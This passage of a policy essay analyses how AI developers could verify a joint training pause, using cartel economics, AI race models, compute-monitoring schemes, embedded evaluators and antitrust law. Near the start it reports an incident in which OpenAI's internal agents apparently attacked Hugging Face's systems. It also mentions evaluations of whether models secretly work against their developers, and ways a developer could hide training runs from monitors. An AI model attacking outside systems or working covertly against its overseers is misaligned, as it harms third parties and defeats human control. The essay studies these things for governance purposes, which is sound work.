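Internal use is harder to see because nobody outside the company uses the model. In May 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published an assessment of the risks from agents that AI companies were using internally in February and March. Accidents can expose such activity sooner. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July, three days after it ended, but the public did not yet know which developer's agents were responsible. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried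 it out, according to its technical report on the incident.

Rivals can learn little from benchmark scores about how a model became good. In December 2024 ARC Prize, which runs a test made of visual puzzles, reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7 percent with one amount of computing and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much. A rival that saw only the higher score could have mistaken the benefit of extra computing at answering time for that of extra training. The size of a training run is also uncertain, even after the model's release. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing used for AI, estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI had probably used less training computing for GPT-5, the stronger model, than for GPT-4.5.

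Epoch AI estimates the power capacity of large data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. These estimates show how much computing a developer could do, but not how it is using that capacity. In late 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model had used 2,048 chips for about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the run would have drawn about 3 megawatts, or 1 percent of the capacity of a 300-megawatt site. Satellite images would not show such a run. Larger runs are harder to hide, but a developer with millions of customers could attribute the power use to serving them.

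An agreement limited to big training runs could also fail to cover most of the work. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research, and that the final training runs of released models took only a minority of the research spending. A developer could stop its final runs and continue the experiments that improve its next model.

DeepSeek's figures also show the weakness of disclosures. The company said the figures excluded earlier research and experiments, but rivals had to take the rest on trust. Since August 2025, European law has required developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks if a general-purpose model passes a threshold of training computation, but the notice does not reach rivals when they would need it.

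Leaks can reveal a project before its release. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project code-named Strawberry, two months before the company released its first reasoning model. The report did not show how far the work had progressed. A researcher hired from a rival can know more than a journalist. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, came from OpenAI in 2025, and someone in his position knows what was under way when he left, though he may have a legal duty not to disclose it.

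### What a strong release proves

Suppose several developers have agreed to pause, and each thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a particular rival has broken the agreement. A rival that has cheated releases a surprisingly strong model with probability 60 percent, while one that has complied does so with probability 20 percent, because it may have improved an existing model by permitted means.

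Out of 1,000 such situations, 100 involve a breach, and 60 of those lead to a strong release. Of the 900 without a breach, 180 also lead to a strong release. If the rival releases a strong model, the chance that it breached is therefore 60/240, or 25 percent. The rival probably complied, even though a strong release is three times as likely after a breach.

If the others resumed training at this point, they would be wrong three times out of four. If each release is independent evidence, a second strong release would raise the chance of a breach to 50 percent and a third to 75 percent. But developers release major models only a few times a year, so waiting for the third could give a cheat a year or more before the others respond.

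These figures also overstate how much a release reveals in the early months of an agreement. If seven months pass between training and release, as with GPT-4, a model that appears in the third month is not evidence of whether the developer has stopped. The two probabilities, assumed above to be 60 and 20 percent, would be almost equal, and suspicion would stay near 10 percent.

A rarer sign can be much stronger evidence. Suppose employees leak word of a forbidden run in 30 percent of breaches, and a false report appears in 1 percent of cases without a breach. A single report then raises the chance of a breach from 10 to 77 percent, while the absence of a report lowers it only to 7 percent.

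### What the cartel models imply

No group of AI developers has announced a joint pause, so applying the theory of collusion to one is a matter of inference.

Releases, leaks and accidents are sudden events. Pearce and colleagues found that sudden bad news can support some cooperation however fast the partners react, but in their model a cheat cannot stop the news from arriving. A cartel member has to make sales to profit from cheating, and those sales take customers from its rivals. An AI developer could instead train a model and keep it for its own researchers, who might use it to speed up their work. If developers reacted only to each other's releases, each would have a reason to hide a new model but not a reason to avoid training it.

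A model release carries its maker's name, so AI developers would know whose model had surprised them, much as the railroads knew which line had gained traffic. Power and chip figures are less helpful for identifying a developer, because cloud companies rent the same data centres to several customers.

Knowing who cheated helps only if the others can penalise that developer alone. Their obvious response is to resume training, but like a price war, this hurts everyone, because it ends the pause and brings back the danger they wanted to avoid. The chemical cartels avoided price wars with compensation, which was possible because both sides valued a ton of lysine in money. A developer that had gained three months on its rivals might have to hand over computing time or the model itself. It would probably resist, and the others would find it hard to agree on how much it owed.

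Rapid progress might increase the temptation to cheat, as a boom does in Rotemberg and Saloner's model. If new AI tools doubled the speed of research, a month of secret training would gain as much as two months did before, while rivals would take just as long to notice. But if developers expect progress to keep accelerating, they also have more to lose if the agreement collapses, as Haltiwanger and Harrington found for cartels facing growing demand. That deterrent would fail if a developer expected its lead to become permanent, because it would have no later punishment to fear. Faster progress may also make a disaster more likely, which would give even a potential cheat more reason to hold back. The cartel evidence cannot show which of these effects would be strongest.

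### When more information raises the risk

The best-known formal models of AI races show what happens when teams do not know how capable their rivals are, but they do not include agreements.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins, so a weaker team can win by cutting safety. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams.

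Their formulas give these chances of disaster with two teams:

| What each team knows | High enmity, capability matters more (e = 1, μ = 2) | Lower enmity, capability matters less (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In the first case, a team that knows nothing raises its chance of winning by 5 percentage points if it cuts its safety by 0.1, but it also adds 10 percentage points to the risk of disaster in the half of races it would have won anyway. The two effects cancel, so it has no reason to cut. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader knows that the other team could overtake it by taking a little more risk. The leader therefore cuts its own safety until overtaking is no longer worthwhile for the other team. With a lead of 0.3, its safety level falls to 0.3.

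Ignorance is safest in both columns. Public information is safer than private information only in the column with lower enmity and less weight on capability.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. Their two competitors are states, and a number called decisiveness determines how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state that leads by 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1 and 98 percent of the time if it is 20. When capabilities become public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety to win. The second effect is larger only in highly decisive races, so public information is safer than private information in other races.

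Fear of an unseen rival can also drive a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who wrote after the war that if he had known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind took more risks. If companies behave similarly, learning that a rival has pulled ahead could lead them to take the risks that monitoring is supposed to prevent.

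These results are not an argument against monitoring a pause, because the teams in these models race once and have made no promises that information about rivals could help enforce. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. The models still suggest that it matters what developers reveal. Proof that a company has stopped training might be safer to share than the exact score of its best model.

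Other models do not yet cover this kind of uncertainty. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) compares a complete pause by countries with a race that carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. It does not model uncertainty about the gap between the countries' capabilities, which it leaves to future work.

### How long a breach can stay hidden

Fudenberg and Koh's two papers come closer to the problem of a joint pause, because their firms react to each other over time. In the July paper, *Racing to Ruin*, two firms each develop their technology until they stop for good. Developing raises profits but may cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits forever, and the danger disappears once both have stopped. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past a certain point. If each finds out only after a random delay, the firm that stops first falls behind, because its rival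 keeps developing until it learns that it can stop too.

Let r be the interest rate, λ the yearly rate at which disaster strikes while anyone is still developing, α the yearly growth in profit from a firm's own progress and β the yearly loss from its rival's. In the simplest version, racing forever is an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than

(λ − α + β)/(rα) years.

With r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, this comes to 15 years. With λ = 0.6, it is seven years. Delays of a few months are far below either figure, so in this model they would not by themselves keep AI developers racing forever. The developers might still waste time, because each would rather stop second.

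When firms distrust each other, however, a modest improvement in monitoring can destroy an agreement that a larger improvement would support. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. With the first set of numbers, both firms can still agree to stop on the same day if news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average. If the average delay is between seven months and 2.3 years, they race in every equilibrium, because proof that a rival has stopped comes soon enough that each firm would rather keep developing until it has that proof. If the delay is shorter than seven months, a firm is willing to stop first because its rival will soon follow.

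In the September paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms choose how fast to develop at every moment. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed, and disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is above it. The firms can avoid all risk by advancing together at the same speed as the threshold. Each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys a model. A firm that cheats can build a lead during this lag and keep it even if its rival then races too.

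Fudenberg and Koh prove that this pacing fails however short the lag if the danger is low enough, and works however long the lag if the danger is high enough. In between, it works only up to some maximum lag. For example, suppose the interest rate is 10 percent and safety advances at half the top speed of development. A year at top speed multiplies a firm's profit by 2.7 if its rival stands still, and cuts the rival's by about 60 percent. The rate of disaster is the same at any distance above the threshold.

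| Rate of disaster per year above the threshold | Longest lag that pacing can survive |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.025 | None |
| 0.03 | 7 weeks |
| 0.05 | 7 months |
| 0.10 | 19 months |
| 0.30 | 5.4 years |
| 0.50 or more | Any |

The seven-month delay between GPT-4's training and release would be about the limit for firms that put the danger at 5 percent a year. The limit depends on the developers' own estimates of the danger, so two companies with the same information about each other could disagree about whether the agreement is worth keeping if one puts the danger at 3 percent a year and the other at 10 percent.

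The model leaves out false alarms, because the news firms receive is late but never wrong. It also assumes that an AI model earns nothing until its developer deploys it, so a company that could use a hidden AI model to speed up its own research would be more tempted to cheat than the table implies. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance to an outside evaluator.

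## Outside checks on AI training as a substitute for mutual observation

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep pace with each other only if they learn of a rival's progress soon enough. An outside checker could help them learn of it sooner. The chemical cartels had someone collect every member's sales figures and sometimes paid auditors to look for false ones. AI developers that agreed to pause would similarly need someone to monitor their computing, tell the others whether training had stopped, and keep the rest secret. Several outside checks exist or are under discussion, but they are mostly meant to determine whether a model is safe, not whether its developer is still training.

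| Check | What exists in early December 2026 | Who gets the findings | Can rivals learn whether training continues? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip and power records | Proposals | An inspector | Yes, if the inspector publishes a verdict |
| Evaluators inside companies | Arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI | The company, then the public after redactions | Only if the evaluators' assignment covers it |
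| External auditors | A voluntary White House accord, and an Illinois law with audits from 2028 | Under the accord, a committee of the company's board | Not under the accord |
| Whistleblowers | Legal protection for some staff in California | State or federal authorities | Only if the report becomes public |
| Government inspection | European Commission powers over general-purpose models | The Commission | No |

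### Checking declared runs against chips and power

The best-known scheme comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit 2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model. Firmware in each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in the chip's memory. The chip's owner would keep records of every training run, detailed enough to show how it produced the snapshots. Inspectors would then check the snapshots from some chips against these records. Chip-producing countries would track every chip to prevent secret stockpiles. Shavit had treaties between states in mind, but companies could use the same procedure.

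Inspectors would need to check the logs of only a small share of a developer's chips. If a developer with 100,000 chips hid a run on 2,048 of them, as many as DeepSeek used for V3, a random sample of 145 chips would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one from the run. With a million chips, the sample would have to be about 1,460 for the same chance. This is Stigler's formula for secret discounts, with the share of chips in the run in place of the chance that a discount leaks. The logs would reveal runs from the past few months. Inspections every three months would be frequent enough for Fudenberg and Koh's pacing if the firms put the danger at 5 percent a year, but not if they put it at 3 percent.

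*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a check that suits a pause better, in which the developer accounts for enough of its chip-hours to show that too few are left for a forbidden run. In 90 days, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours. If the smallest forbidden run takes 20 million, the developer has to document permitted work for 91 percent of the total. If the agreement also forbids a run as small as DeepSeek's, the figure is 99 percent. A data centre that both sides trust could re-run a few of the declared jobs to test whether they are real.

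Electricity records could be used to check a site's declared computing jobs. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a site that draws 30 megawatts is running about 20,000 chips, so if its declared jobs use only 15,000, then 5,000 are unaccounted for. The records would not show what those chips were doing, since a busy chip draws power whether it is training a model or answering customers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes chips that issue signed certificates of the size of a job and the hours worked, and help distinguish training from serving customers.

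Another approach is to prevent large training runs instead of detecting them. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into small groups with slow connections between them. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, and each group has to send 2 bytes per parameter after each training step. At 1 gigabit per second, one exchange takes about 4.4 hours, so 10,000 steps would take about five years. The same connection could easily carry the chips' answers to customers.

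But developers are learning to train with less communication. If the groups exchanged results only once every 100 steps, the exchanges in this example would take less than three weeks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats training spread over many small sites as a challenge for inspections that look for hidden clusters. Its remedies include checking data-centre suppliers' records and infrared satellite images. It notes that a very scattered network would probably need many accomplices, any of whom could expose it.

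Better training methods are harder to deal with. If they halved the computing needed for a given model every year, then two years after the developers signed, a limit of 20 million chip-hours would allow a model that originally needed 80 million. The developers would have to keep lowering the limit and argue each time about how far.

Scher and Thiergart consider many of the technical tools not yet feasible, though inspections can often replace them. Some people who want these tools also worry about them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that technology for verifying how people use chips could also give someone far-reaching control over them, and mentions limiting it to voluntary checks.

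### Evaluators who work inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised to give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, citing the precedent of government supervisors who work alongside the staff of some banks. He called this access the key step towards being able to verify any commitment to slow down. Altman promised the same access at OpenAI.

Anthropic started with METR, which had assessed agents inside AI companies earlier in the year. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR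 may publicly object to. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

Evaluators with METR's access could probably tell rivals what they most want to know, which is whether a company has delayed training as it claims. At the end of November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model, the first stage of a training run. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported that the start had moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Someone with access to the company's computing schedule could confirm the delay in a sentence, without knowing anything about the model's design.

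METR's task, however, is to assess risk. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. A pause would depend on that information, so the evaluator would have to see it and publish only a conclusion. Rahman's mediator similarly keeps each firm's score secret.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests.

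In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that these arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators get no access to OpenAI's internal chat, and none will check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although partners in a pause would worry most about a hidden model of that kind. METR will learn a lot about one training run, but its assignment does not include finding out whether there are others.

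Developers fear that evaluators will carry secrets to their rivals. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* described talks about having company staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That ban would complicate a joint pause, because each developer would want to know that the others faced equally strict checks. Separate teams could address this by agreeing on a test in advance and publishing only whether each company passed.

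The evaluators also depend on the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluations, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. Their worry is plausible, since the lysine producers trusted their accounts to a manager whose own employer was hiding sales.

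### Auditors, insiders and inspectors

On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team test the monitoring, and bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. Its four layers of control also don't include a limit on training, so a company could receive a good audit report during its largest training run ever.

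Auditing a pause might be easier than auditing safety. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, explained that test results are weak evidence of how a model behaves in other settings. An auditor checking a pause only has to find out whether a large training job ran last month, and can look for it in the records. Illinois law will require audits, but only from 2028.

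Employees can report information that isn't in any record. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Secretly breaking a private promise to pause might be neither, but it would be a violation if the developer had written the pause into the safety framework that the law requires it to publish and follow. Developers could avoid this by promising less in that framework than elsewhere. Anthropic already has a separate framework for SB 53 alongside its own scaling policy, as thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

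Fear of dismissal also makes employees less useful as a check. In October OpenAI fired three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. If fear cut the share of breaches that employees leaked from the 30 percent assumed earlier to 10 percent, and false reports stayed as common, a report would raise the estimated chance of a breach to 53 percent instead of 77.

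Governments have the strongest powers, at least in Europe. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and order a developer to withdraw one from the European market. It can fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission has to keep business secrets confidential, so rivals learn little from its inspections. Its powers also might not cover a model that a developer never offered to customers.

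*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that American law go further. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and the authorities could block training when a model's abilities ran ahead of its safeguards. Developers would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. Chip records would be a poor way to check this rule, because they look much the same whether a model is working for the company's researchers or serving customers. An evaluator with access to internal usage logs could check it better.

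### What a second sign adds, and what could follow

Of the 240 strong releases in the earlier example, 60 came from a rival that had broken the agreement. Suppose an inspector examines the rival's computing records and reports a forbidden run in 80 percent of breaches and, by mistake, in 10 percent of cases without one. Across the 240 releases, that makes 48 correct reports and 18 false ones, so an adverse report raises the chance of a breach from 25 percent to about 73 percent. A clean report lowers it from 25 percent to about 7 percent. Without the evidence of the strong release, an adverse report would raise the chance from 10 percent to about 47 percent.

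The calculation assumes that the two signs go wrong for different reasons, but both errors could have the same cause. A rival that improved an old model by permitted means could release something surprisingly strong, and its records of that work could look like those of a forbidden run. If this raised the inspector's rate of false reports to 25 percent after a strong release, the chance of a breach would be 52 percent.

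Even if 73 percent of accused developers were guilty, more than one in four would be innocent, so a closer inspection would be a sensible first response. If it confirmed the breach, a fine would hurt only the developer that cheated, unlike a return to training by everyone. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum European fine is $1.5 billion, while SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. If inspectors caught 80 percent of breaches, the expected fines would be at most $1.2 billion and $0.8 million. The European fine might deter a developer that hoped to gain a few months, but neither fine would deter one that expected a permanent lead.

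Both fines punish violations of a law, not of a private agreement. Developers could instead deposit money with a third party and forfeit it after a confirmed breach, a modest version of the fines that Sannikov and Skrzypacz considered. A developer that cheated might sue to recover its deposit, and the court might refuse to enforce an illegal agreement.

### Whether competition law allows a joint pause

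The law firm Holland & Knight warned in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a coordinated slowdown could count as an agreement to restrict output, which the Sherman Act forbids, and that existing legal protection for joint research only partly covers such a slowdown.

Six days after Amodei's September essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the first lawsuit, suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. They object only if the companies agree to slow down, not if each does so on its own. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, points out that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. The plaintiffs will have to persuade the court that executives' praise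 for an essay amounted to an agreement.

Lawyers disagree about the antitrust question, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the developers have weakened their position by what they said, because competition economists look at whether an agreement reduces output, not at why. He suggests they should have emphasized joint safety procedures and let any delay follow from those.

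Joint safety work carries antitrust risks. Roger Alford, a law professor and former antitrust official, warned that an agreement not to deploy safety measures could count as collusion on quality. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

The developers disagree about whether they need permission. Amodei wanted the government to mediate talks between the companies or at least make them possible. Altman replied that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption to start work on safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Both could be right if Altman meant work on evaluators and common standards, and Amodei meant talks about limiting the pace of development.

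If developers sent each other their computing schedules, the schedules would resemble the detailed sales figures that the Commission stopped tractor suppliers from sharing. A published statement that a company has passed an inspection reveals much less, and customers can read it too. But if the pause were illegal, even a list of the companies that had passed would help prove that the agreement existed.

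A law limiting training would avoid much of this difficulty, because developers that obey it have not made an agreement with each other. American law also generally protects companies that lobby together for regulation. The present administration has shown little interest. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported a similar reaction to the companies' approaches to Congress and regulators. For now, each developer can invite inspectors and announce its own pause, but promising to pause only as long as its rivals do comes closer to the agreement that the plaintiffs allege.
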